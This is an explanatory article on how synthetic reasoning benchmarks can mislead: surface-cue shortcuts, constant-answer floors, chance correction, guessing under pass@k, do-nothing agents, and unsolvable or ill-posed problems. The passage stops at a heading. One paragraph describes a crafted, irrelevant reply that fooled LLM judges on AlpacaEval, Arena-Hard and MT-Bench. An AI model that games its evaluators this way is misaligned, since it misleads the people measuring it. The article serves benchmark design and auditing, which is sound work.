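# Shortcuts, constant answers and difficulty labels in synthetic reasoning benchmarks

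## What a synthetic reasoning benchmark is and how its score can mislead

A synthetic reasoning benchmark is a test for language models in which one computer program writes the problems and another, usually an exact solver from logic or mathematics, works out the correct answers. The problems tend to look like puzzles. A problem might give a few facts and rules and ask what follows from them, or show a diagram of a system and ask whether it can get stuck. A model answers hundreds or thousands of these, and researchers usually treat the share it gets right as a measure of how well it reasons. This score can mislead because the model may be able to find the answers without the reasoning the problems are meant to test, and because the problems labelled harder may not be harder.

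Writing good reasoning problems by hand is slow and expensive, while a program can generate as many as anyone wants. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) describes the answers to such problems as exact supervision, because a solver has verified them. Researchers can also adjust the program to produce longer or more complicated problems once models have mastered the easy ones. And a newly generated problem cannot have been in a model's training data. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) gives all of these reasons for its library of more than 100 problem-writing programs.

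New problems protect less against memorization than they seem to, because they can still be of a familiar kind. Reasoning Gym exists largely to train models, and when Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on some of its algebra tasks, accuracy on an algebra task left out of the training rose by 11.7 percentage points. A good score on new problems from a well-known program may therefore partly reflect practice.

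### The parts of a benchmark

The RuleTaker dataset is an early and clearly documented case. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced it in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to test whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English. Their generator, the program that writes the problems, first makes up a small world of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 if-then rules. A solver then applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The number of possible facts is finite, so the procedure always ends, and the final list is complete.

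That list supplies the labels, or correct answers. A statement is true if it is on the list and counts as false otherwise. Simple templates turn the logic into English. The difficulty setting is the number of rounds of inference in the shallowest proof, from 0 (the text already contains the statement) to 5. The score is accuracy, and random guessing gets 50% because Clark and colleagues kept true and false answers equally common. An instance is one problem together with its correct answer.

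Newer benchmarks have the same parts with harder content. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) generates Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places, and questions about them, such as whether the system can ever reach a deadlock. An exact solver called TINA, or a counterexample, confirms the answers. There are 1,600 questions at each of three difficulty levels, and only an exact match with the correct answer counts. Guessing earns about 25%, because half of the score comes from balanced yes-or-no questions and the other half from questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. At the hard level, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting scored 77.8%, but several other models scored within a point or two of what guessing earns.

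### A small example

The following instance has the same form as the ones that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used to train and test BERT, an older and much smaller language model:

- Fact: Alice is kind.
- Fact: Alice is tall.
- Rule 1: If Alice is kind, then Alice is patient.
- Rule 2: If Alice is patient, then Alice is careful.
- Rule 3: If Alice is careful, then Alice is reliable.
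- Question: Does it follow that Alice is reliable?

It does, in three steps. Alice is kind, so she is patient, which makes her careful, which makes her reliable. Her height is irrelevant. If rule 2 ended in "cheerful" instead of "careful", the solver could still work out that Alice is patient and cheerful, but it would then have no rule left to apply, and the answer would be no. This "no" means only that the facts and rules don't establish that Alice is reliable. Some benchmarks add a third answer, "undetermined", for such cases and keep "no" for statements that the text contradicts.

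Suppose a generator produces a hundred instances like these, and the answer to seventy of them is yes. A program that always prints "yes" will score 70%. A response that does not depend on the instance is called a degenerate answer, and the score of a rule that ignores the problem's content is called a trivial baseline. A model that scores 72% on this set is only two points above that baseline, which is almost no evidence that it can reason.

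Making the two answers equally common removes that problem, but the number of rules can still predict the answer. Adding a rule can turn a "no" into a "yes" by supplying a missing link, but if the rules contain no negation, it can never turn a "yes" into a "no", because the old proof still works. So if the generator draws its rules at random, problems with many rules will have the answer yes more often. Zhang and colleagues found that the answer was yes for 92.7% of their random problems with 80 rules, against about half of those with 38. Someone could therefore beat a coin toss by counting the rules without reading them. The number of rules is then a surface cue, which is an easily counted property of the text that predicts the answer.

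The Alice instance is a good problem by itself, and both of these faults appear only when it is viewed alongside the other instances. Other faults can occur within a single instance. For example, while adding rules at random, the generator might write "If Alice is tall, then Alice is reliable." The answer would still be yes and the three-step proof would still be valid, but there would now be a one-step proof as well, so the difficulty label of three would be wrong. A model that used the shorter proof would be reasoning validly, but in fewer steps than the label indicates.

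A problem can easily need fewer steps than intended when its generator works by planting, which means starting from a proof of the desired length and writing the problem around it. Juran and colleagues point out that a planted five-step proof shows that five steps are enough, but not that all five are needed. They therefore count the steps that occur in every possible proof. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the facts and rules first and then looking for the shallowest proof.

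Finally, we can add thirty rules like "If Alice is hungry, then Alice is grumpy", where nothing in the text makes Alice hungry. The problem is now several times as long, but the deduction takes the same three steps, although a reader must search more text to find them. Material that the answer does not depend on is called a distractor. In most of their tasks, Koussios and colleagues use one setting for distractors and another for how much structure determines the answer, so that a researcher can change one without the other.

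Many generators have no such separation, so one setting can introduce several faults at once. Suppose the difficulty setting for Alice problems only adds random rules. Turning it up makes the text longer, makes "yes" a better guess, and creates more chances for an accidental short proof. A model's accuracy on the "hard" set could go up or down for any of these reasons, none of which has much to do with how many steps the model can chain together.

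### Two separate questions

A person judging a benchmark therefore has to find out whether a correct answer shows that the model did the reasoning the instance was meant to test, and whether a higher difficulty label means that an instance needs more reasoning. These are separate questions, because a benchmark can pass on one and fail on the other.

In ProofWriter, a successor to RuleTaker, the wording of a statement often reveals the answer. Juran and colleagues found its difficulty labels sound, since a problem labelled five steps deep does need about five. But in the test set, 96% of the statements that the text contradicts contain a negation, compared with only 7% of the statements that follow from it. On those two kinds of problem, answering "contradicted" whenever there is a negation and "follows" otherwise gets 96% of the first kind and 93% of the second right, an average of 94.5%,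 without using any of the facts or rules. FLD×2, another dataset of generated proofs, has a weakness in its difficulty labels instead. Its answers agreed with an exact solver on all 455 problems that Juran and colleagues sampled, but its five-step problems contain only about two steps that no proof can avoid.

People often confuse the second question with whether models find the instance hard. Juran and colleagues separate the two. A solver can guarantee an answer, and a proof checker can guarantee which steps are necessary under a stated set of rules, but difficulty for models can only be measured. This distinction affects what a falling score means. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, dropped by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks. They took drops like these to suggest that models may be applying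 solution templates instead of robust strategies. That may be right, but it assumes that the hard settings demand more of the same reasoning. The drop alone cannot establish that, because longer inputs or less familiar wording could also lower a score.

### Where the concern comes from

Concern about correct answers obtained the wrong way predates computing. In the early 1900s a Berlin mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read and tell the date, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the performances in *Clever Hans*, which appeared in English in 1911.

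Pfungst mainly tested Hans by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the tests knowing the result. Large blinders helped to locate the cue. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Questioners jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping.

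Two details from the book also apply to benchmarks. Hans tended to tap three times under all sorts of conditions, so Pfungst gave him little credit when the right answer was three, which is the right way to treat a degenerate answer. An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of the 108 tests with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these among the tests in which the horse could not see and concluded that it needed no visual signs, so the weak control made a shortcut look like an ability.

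In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not have been enough to work out the answer. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the classifier got 67% right, while always giving the most common answer would have got 34.3%.

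The hypothesis-only classifier worked because of how people had written the hypotheses. When asked for a contradiction, paid workers often used "not" or "nobody". When asked for something that might be true, they tended to add a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family. These cues also raised the scores of models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested got 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the instances that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

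Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a single account of cases like these, for which "the Clever Hans effect" is one of the older names. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures from the same source but no better than guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it had learned to use their positions. Shape, size and position all work equally well on the original pictures, so testing on pictures from the same source can't show which one the network is using.

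Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the standard test but fails on systematically different data. For reasoning benchmarks, a broader definition is more useful, in which a shortcut is any way to reach the correct answer without the reasoning the instance was built to test. The one-step proof that Alice is reliable would count as a shortcut only under the broader definition, because it is valid logic and never fails on different data.

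### Why generated problems are not exempt

Hans took his cues from his questioners, and the cues in SNLI came from workers in a hurry, but automatically built datasets can contain such cues too, and automating dataset construction doesn't seem to determine whether they appear. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the half-input test on ten datasets, with scores above those for the most common answer on six. One of the six, SPR, was built with templates that automatically turned existing annotations into sentence pairs. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 86.6% on it, against 65.4% for the most common answer and 80.6% for the best previously reported result using both sentences. On DPR, another automatically built dataset, the hypothesis-only model did no better than the most common answer.

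A program builds every example by the same rules, so a cue created by those rules can recur throughout the dataset. RuleTaker's generator, for example, makes false statements by negating conclusions it has proved, which by itself would make "not" a near-perfect sign of "false". Clark and colleagues also included statements that the solver could not prove and negated half of those to make true ones, which cancels out the cue. But if a later dataset gives the unprovable statements a third answer, they no longer balance the use of "not" between true and false statements. That is probably how ProofWriter ended up with its negation cue, though Juran and colleagues report only the cue and not its origin.

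An unlimited supply of problems doesn't help either if they are all generated by the same method. Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators for Alice-style problems. One picked facts and rules at random and then computed the answers, and the other picked the answers first and then wrote rules to fit. Either one could in principle produce every problem in the space. BERT, trained on hundreds of thousands of instances from the first generator, correctly answered 95.5% of that generator's deepest problems but 57.3% of equally deep problems from the second.

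## Computing what a constant answer or a blind guess would score

The cheapest check on a benchmark comes before any model has seen it. Its builder can compute several trivial baselines, the scores of rules that ignore the problems' content, and take the highest as the floor. Five rules are worth trying:

1. Give the most common answer in the whole benchmark every time.
2. Give the most common answer within each task and difficulty level. A model can usually recognize the task from its wording and can often guess the level from the length of the text, so it could follow this rule without solving anything.
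3. Pick at random among the allowed answers.
4. In tasks with numeric answers, always give the most frequent number.
5. Send an empty reply through the real grading program, and then a fixed one such as "no solution".

The first four need only the list of correct answers. The fifth has to be run, because the result depends on how the grader treats replies its programmer didn't expect.

Picking one answer for each difficulty level can score higher than giving the same answer to every problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, and the answer is yes for 70 of the easy ones, 50 of the medium ones and 30 of the hard ones. Always saying yes scores 50%, because half of all the answers are yes. Saying yes to the easy and medium problems and no to the hard ones gets 190 out of 300, or 63%.

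In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) asked language models whether logical formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. They first generated 320 random formulas at each of five ratios of clauses (short conditions) to variables. Almost every formula is satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none is when there are many. They point out that answering "satisfiable" at the low ratios and "unsatisfiable" at the high ones therefore gets a very good score.

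The floor for a benchmark is usually higher than the random-guessing score that most readers have in mind. If every problem has the same three options, the most common answer is correct at least a third of the time, so always giving that answer scores at least as well as guessing. Suppose that guessing scores 33%, always answering yes scores 60%, and a model scores 62%. The model is 29 points above guessing but only 2 points above the constant answer. A score can only rule out simple strategies that score lower, so the floor to report is the score of the best simple strategy.

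Choosing the best constant answer separately for each small group of test problems can set the floor too high. If a fair generator writes yes/no problems in groups of 20, the more common answer in a group will make up about 59% of it on average, just by chance, so a sound benchmark would appear to have a floor of 59% instead of 50%. The builder can avoid this by finding each group's most common answer in a large separate batch of generated problems and then scoring that answer on the test set.

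### Correcting a score for the floor

Once the floor is known, a simple formula rescales the score:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The rescaled score, (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor), is 0 at the floor, 1 for perfect accuracy and negative below the floor. On balanced yes/no problems, where the floor is 0.50, an accuracy of 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24.

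Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the problems and gets the others right at the floor rate *f*. Its accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, and solving for *s* gives the formula. A model that solved 24% of the problems and tossed a coin for the rest would score 62%. A real model might instead fall for the same trap on every problem it can't solve and do worse than a coin there, so 0.24 is a rescaled score and may not be the share of problems the model solved.

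When a benchmark mixes several kinds of task, it is better to correct the score for each kind separately. PetriBench's overall floor of about 25%, for example, averages equally over yes/no and whole-number categories. A model that gets 50% in every category and a model that gets 100% on the yes/no categories and 0% on the others would both average 50%, which becomes 0.33 when corrected with the overall floor. If we correct each category first, taking the floor for whole numbers as zero, the first model gets 0.25, because its yes/no answers are no better than guessing, and the second gets 0.50.

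A guesser's score also varies by luck. Its standard error on *n* problems is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), or about 3.5 percentage points for 200 balanced yes/no problems. About 95% of guessers will score within two standard errors of the floor, so any score from roughly 43% to 57% is compatible with guessing. A score of 62% is outside that range, but the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69%, which puts the corrected score between about 0.11 and 0.37. With 2,000 problems, the range for guessing would shrink to about 48% to 52%.

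Testing many models makes lucky scores more likely. Koussios and colleagues ran 36 model configurations on PetriBench, which has 200 questions at each difficulty level about boundedness (whether the number of tokens in a Petri net has an upper limit). If all 36 had been guessing, we would still expect about two to score below 43% or above 57% at each level. Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort scored 54% on the easy boundedness questions, 46% on the medium ones and 58% on the hard ones, but this doesn't show that the hard questions are easier for it.

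A score well below the floor often has a simple explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 38% on the medium boundedness questions, which is too low for plain guessing. Koussios and colleagues also found that it failed to give a readable final answer far more often than any other model, and unreadable answers count as wrong.

### Signs that a model is giving one answer

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a model favours one answer, so it helps to split it by class. The recall on "yes" is the share of yes-problems that the model answers yes, and the recall on "no" is the same for no-problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

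balanced accuracy = (recall on yes + recall on no) / 2

A model that always answers yes has a recall of 100% for yes and 0% for no, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however common yes is. But the rule that changes its answer by difficulty level still gets a balanced accuracy of 63% in the example with 300 problems, because the two answers are equally common overall. Computing balanced accuracy within each level fixes this.

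The Matthews correlation coefficient is another common summary. It uses four counts: yes-problems answered yes (TP), no-problems answered no (TN), no-problems answered yes (FP) and yes-problems answered no (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation between the answers and the truth. It is undefined if any of the four sums in its denominator is zero. That happens when the model gives the same answer to every problem, which is the behavior we would want the coefficient to detect, or when the test set contains only one kind of problem. Zhang, Chen and Chen had to leave it out at many of their clause ratios for these reasons.

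Even when it is defined, the Matthews coefficient can favor a lopsided model over a balanced one with the same accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-problems and 100 no-problems. One model gets 62 of each right, and another gets 94 of the yes-problems and 30 of the no-problems. Both have an accuracy of 62% and a corrected accuracy of 0.24. The Matthews coefficient is 0.24 for the first but 0.31 for the second, because the second model rarely answers no and is usually right when it does. If the results table gives both recalls, there is no need to argue about which summary is fairer.

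The recalls also make constant answering easy to spot, since one will be near 100% and the other near 0%. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and o1, and most leaned heavily towards "satisfiable". On the random formulas, most were close to 100% accurate at the lowest clause ratio, where nearly everything is satisfiable, and fell towards 0% at the two highest, where nearly nothing is. On a set with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, every model except GPT-5 scored around 50% on formulas with 25 or more variables. Always answering "satisfiable" scores exactly 50% on such a set, and zero on pair accuracy, the share of matched pairs with both members right.

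Someone who answers 200 balanced problems by tossing a coin will get exactly 100 right only about 6% of the time. When several models all score 50.0%, as some do on PetriBench's hard boundedness questions, a constant answer is therefore a much better explanation than guessing. Most of the configurations that Koussios and colleagues tested also did substantially better on unbounded nets than on bounded ones, even with unreadable answers excluded, as we would expect from models that tend to answer "unbounded" when unsure.

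### Test sets that lack one of the answers

When the possible answers are "follows", "contradicted" and "undetermined", a common score is the average of the recalls for all three. This score is misleading if the test set has no undetermined problems, because every "undetermined" answer is then wrong and a model can raise its score just by giving that answer less often.

If a benchmark allows the answers "follows", "contradicted" and "undetermined", but its test set is split evenly between the first two, always answering "follows" scores 50%. Guessing uniformly among the three answers scores only 33%, so a model at 45% would beat chance but do worse than a constant answer. A model's score can also rise without any improvement in its reasoning. A model that can't tell "follows" from "contradicted" will score 44% if it answers "undetermined" 12% of the time and guesses evenly between the other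 two otherwise, and 49% if it answers "undetermined" only 2% of the time.

Juran and colleagues ran into this while searching for the best mixture of training data for a small model. Two of their test sets, FLD×2 and ModalBench, have no problems whose correct answer is "undetermined". The search maximized the three-way average and picked a mixture whose model answered "undetermined" on 2% of the FLD×2 problems, compared with 12% for a model trained on an even mixture. On pairs of problems that differ only in the sentence about whether unlisted facts count as false, the first model scored 0.44 and the second 0.68. The search therefore seems to have found a model that had mostly stopped answering "undetermined".

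Two separate figures replaced the average. The first, two-way accuracy, covers only the problems whose answer is "follows" or "contradicted" and measures how often the model ranks the correct label above the other. How often the model outputs "undetermined" doesn't affect this figure, because that label isn't an option. The second figure is how often the model outputs "undetermined", which a reader can compare with how often that is the correct answer.

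### Scores that allow many attempts

Some researchers let a model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. They call this measure coverage, or pass@k. The score from blind guessing rises quickly with k. On yes/no problems, a guesser with two attempts can answer yes once and no once, and so score 100%. A guesser who tosses a coin for each attempt would solve about 97% of the problems with five attempts at each.

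Guessing can also matter for problems with numeric answers, though this is less obvious. In earlier work, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH dataset of mathematics problems with one attempt but 57% with 10,000 attempts. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) investigated whether guessing could explain this improvement more simply than hidden ability in small models. The ten most frequent answers in MATH's training set are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10, and enough guesses will hit numbers like these.

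Their baseline lists the k most frequent training-set answers and uses the same list for every problem. They compared this with up to 1,000 model attempts on 128 MATH problems and on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions such as what position a footballer plays. For EntityQuestions, they made a separate list for each type of question. They also tried a mixture that takes the first few answers from the model and the rest from the list.

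With 1,000 guesses, the list alone covered 73% of the MATH problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the strongest model Yona and colleagues tested on MATH, covered 97% with 1,000 attempts, but ten of its attempts followed by 990 answers from the list covered 91%. Every Pythia model, including the largest at 12 billion parameters, covered less than the list. Yona and colleagues rescale coverage with the same formula as chance-corrected accuracy, using the list's coverage as the floor. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then scores 0.89, and the Pythia models score below zero.

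On EntityQuestions, the list beat every model tested once k was large enough. Its performance depended on the number of distinct answers. In a closer comparison with Gemini Flash, the list won on the question types with the fewest distinct training answers (as few as 52) and lost on those with the most (up to 9,608).

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the list never repeats an answer, while a model sampled 1,000 times repeats many and so tries fewer different ones. Scoring below the list therefore doesn't prove that a model is only guessing. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the correct final answer and found wrong reasoning in nine, which suggests guessing, though the sample is small. This doesn't hold for every model. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the correct final answer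 on easier mathematics problems, and found that the reasoning was valid in over 90% of them.

Making such a list takes little knowledge of the benchmark. On MATH, counting upwards from 1 did about as well as the training-set list for the first hundred or so guesses. After that, the training-set list did better because it also includes common fractions and negative numbers. The builder of a synthetic benchmark can get the answer frequencies from a separate batch of generated problems and plot the list's coverage beside the model's at every k. The same check is useful before training a model on its own successful attempts, because some of them may have reached a common number through bad reasoning.

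### Doing nothing and saying the same thing

Tasks in which a model has to act can also have surprisingly high floors. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents, language models that can use software tools, on customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct version, and in some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

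Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In those tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore tried an agent that does nothing. It passed 6.0% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time. Another trivial agent, which outputs all the data it has, passed 9.6% of the shop tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks check only for a short piece of text such as "4".

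Requiring reliability makes this problem worse. Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, a stricter score that counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. Real agents score lower as k rises, and the GPT-4o agent fell below 25% on the shop tasks at k = 8. An agent that does nothing gets the same result on every attempt, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a separate check of the official grader, in which an empty run passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks (4.3%), about two fewer than Zhu and colleagues' figure. The check confirms that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still has many tasks in which the agent should refuse, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), so anyone using it should run a do-nothing agent on it too.

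Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report the score of a trivial agent. It also helps to look separately at tasks that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, as *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) does in a reanalysis of τ-bench airline results. One agent had scored poorly partly because the grader never ran on many of its conversations. Grading them raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. The gain could have come from tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, so the researchers checked 23 newly passing runs on tasks that required a database change. The agent had made the required change in all 23.

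Puzzle benchmarks can have the same fault. Suppose a model has to list every solution, and the correct response to an unsolvable puzzle is an empty list. If the grading program turns a blank or garbled reply into an empty list, a model that never gives a readable answer will get full marks on the unsolvable puzzles. Requiring the model to state that there is no solution stops blank replies from passing, but a model that always states this will still pass on those puzzles, so the score for a constant answer needs computing either way.

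When a language model does the grading, even an empty or irrelevant reply can score well. Zhu and colleagues found that the language-model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was "N/A". An earlier paper, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tested a single reply that was unrelated to any of the instructions and was submitted every time. That reply got a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares two replies, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

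Zheng and colleagues designed that reply to fool the judge, so an ordinary constant answer would score much lower. They did not use the benchmarks' own instructions to design it, so keeping test questions secret would not prevent this. These results are from 2024, and newer judges may be harder to fool. Most synthetic reasoning benchmarks avoid the problem because a program compares the final answer with the solver's. The problem returns if a language model also grades the explanation, in which case evaluators should test the judge on a fixed explanation before it grades any real ones.

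## Balancing solvable and unsolvable instances

Leaving unsolvable problems out of a benchmark, as some builders do, prevents a model from earning marks by guessing "no solution", but it also lets the model assume that every problem has a solution. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) singles out ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, for presupposing that a solution exists.

Suppose two readers are solving a whodunit with four suspects. Both rule out three of them, but only one reader checks that the fourth fits all the clues before answering. If every puzzle has a solution, the two readers always give the same answer, so their answers can't show which of them checks. Their answers differ only when the puzzle has no solution because the fourth suspect has an alibi too.

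Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 100 unsolvable problems in Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model lists the moves that will rearrange some stacks of blocks. They made each problem unsolvable by adding one condition to the goal. For example, if a goal asked for block A on B and B on C, the extra condition might put C on A. The model recognized 27% of the problems as unsolvable, wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54%, and did neither for the other 19%. In the same study, o1 also called some solvable problems impossible, so a benchmark needs both kinds of problem to measure both mistakes.

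SATBench has both. Each of its 2,100 puzzles tells a short story, lists some conditions and asks whether they can all hold at once. The hard ones have 31 to 50 conditions, and these are some of the accuracies on them:

| Model | Solvable puzzles | Unsolvable puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 13.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 62.3% |
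| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% |

On the solvable puzzles alone, GPT-4o-mini beats DeepSeek-R1 by 18 points. On all the puzzles it does about as well as a coin.

Across all 22 models, average accuracy on the hard puzzles was 67.3% for solvable ones and 39.3% for unsolvable ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unsolvable puzzles are harder because finding one solution settles a solvable puzzle, while proving that none exists can require searching every combination. That is true, but it can't fully explain the low score, because a model that found the unsolvable puzzles too hard and guessed evenly would still get 50% of them right. To average 39%, the models must have favoured the answer "solvable".

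These models date from 2024 and 2025, but many of the 2026 results on PetriBench were lopsided too.

### No solution, too little information, or a bad question

Problems without an answer can be unsolvable in different senses. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are each giving a talk, either in the morning or in the afternoon. Ann and Ben have to speak in different halves of the day, and so do Ben and Cal. There are two solutions, one with Ben in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and one the other way round.

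If we add that Ann and Cal must also be in different halves, there is no solution, because three people can't all be in different halves of one day. Without that condition, whether Ann speaks in the morning is undetermined, because she does in one solution and doesn't in the other. If the organizer says that Ann and Ben shouldn't speak "too close together" without saying what counts as close, the problem is ill-posed, because it is too vague to have a definite answer.

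The question also has to make sense when no solution exists. If the conditions contradict each other, "Is there a timetable?" can be correctly answered "no", but "When does Ann speak?" wrongly assumes that there is a timetable.

An exact solver can sort out everything except the ill-posed problems. To label a statement such as "Ann speaks in the morning", the builder runs the solver twice, once with the statement added to the conditions and once with its opposite added:

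| With the statement added | With its opposite added | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Has a solution | No solution | The statement follows |
| No solution | Has a solution | The conditions contradict the statement |
| Has a solution | Has a solution | Undetermined |
| No solution | No solution | The conditions contradict each other |

The builder can make an undetermined problem by deleting a condition that the answer depends on and then running both checks again, since the remaining conditions may still determine the answer. For an unsolvable problem, the builder can add conditions until the solver proves that nothing satisfies them all, or generate problems at random and keep those that the solver proves unsolvable.

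The labels "solvable" and "unsolvable" need different checks. Anyone can confirm that a problem is solvable by substituting the solution into the conditions. A label of "unsolvable" depends on the solver having searched correctly, so it is worth running a second solver or checking the first one's proof with a separate program. A timeout does not show that a problem is unsolvable. Problems labeled solvable still need to be checked, because researchers have marked models down for failing River Crossing puzzles that turned out to be impossible.

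The solver's label also applies to the formula, not to the English story written from it. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each formula into a story, and a hand check of 100 puzzles found that the conditions were translated correctly 97% of the time. In one failure, the formula meant that having one project would commit Dr. Brown to a second, but the story made the second depend on not having the first. An error like this can make an unsolvable puzzle solvable without changing its label. To catch such errors, the researchers had a language model translate the stories back into formulas and dropped any puzzle for which the solver's result changed.

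How often a model answers "unknown" on undetermined problems also depends heavily on the instructions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms*, tested models on logic problems, half of which had the answer "unknown". When the instructions defined each possible answer, GPT-4o got 63% of the true-or-false problems and 27% of the unknown ones right. When the instructions only listed the possible answers, those figures were 12% and 70%, though overall accuracy fell only from 45% to 41%. The models are old, but a benchmark builder who includes undetermined problems should still define the labels in the prompt and report accuracy for each one.

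No solver can certify that a question is ill-posed, because a solver requires a precise problem as input. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, therefore checked their flawed problems by hand. They had DeepSeek-R1 edit ordinary math problems to introduce a flaw, such as missing information, mixed-up units or contradictory conditions. After the check, 1,129 flawed problems remained, each paired with its original.

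In one of the originals, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of what remains and gives his daughter $700, so he has $800 left. In the edited version he donates three quarters instead, which leaves him with −$200. The arithmetic still works, so the problem is flawed only if we assume he can't borrow, which it doesn't state. Reasonable people could disagree about that assumption in a way they couldn't about whether a formula has a solution.

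GPT-4o solved 86% of the original problems and scored 61% on the flawed versions, where vague diagnoses earned half marks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 89% and scored 27%. Counting only flawed problems whose originals the model could solve barely changes these scores (62% and 28%), so a lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain the low scores on flawed problems.

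In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid mathematicians to write research-level problems and kept 99 submissions that reviewers had rejected as ill-posed because of contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. These flaws were accidental, which probably makes them more natural than planted ones. A model gets credit only if it points out what is wrong, so simply refusing to answer isn't enough.

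GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, had the highest average score on the 99 flawed problems, at 49.5%. GPT-OSS-120B followed with 43.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 26.6% and Qwen3-235B only 2.7%. Skill at solving the benchmark's 340 well-posed research problems didn't carry over to the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro led on the well-posed problems with 30.4%, while GLM-5 got 9.6%. More reasoning effort and room for longer answers didn't clearly help with the flawed problems either. With both, GPT-OSS-120B went from solving 18.5% of the research problems in at least one of three attempts to solving 29.7%, but on the flawed problems it went from 60.6% to 55.6%, a drop small enough to be chance.

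All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may well do better. The 99 problems are also all flawed, so they can't measure how often a model objects to a sound problem. A model that objected to every problem and gave a plausible reason would do well on these 99 but badly on the 340 well-posed problems, so the two scores should be reported together.

### Balance at every size

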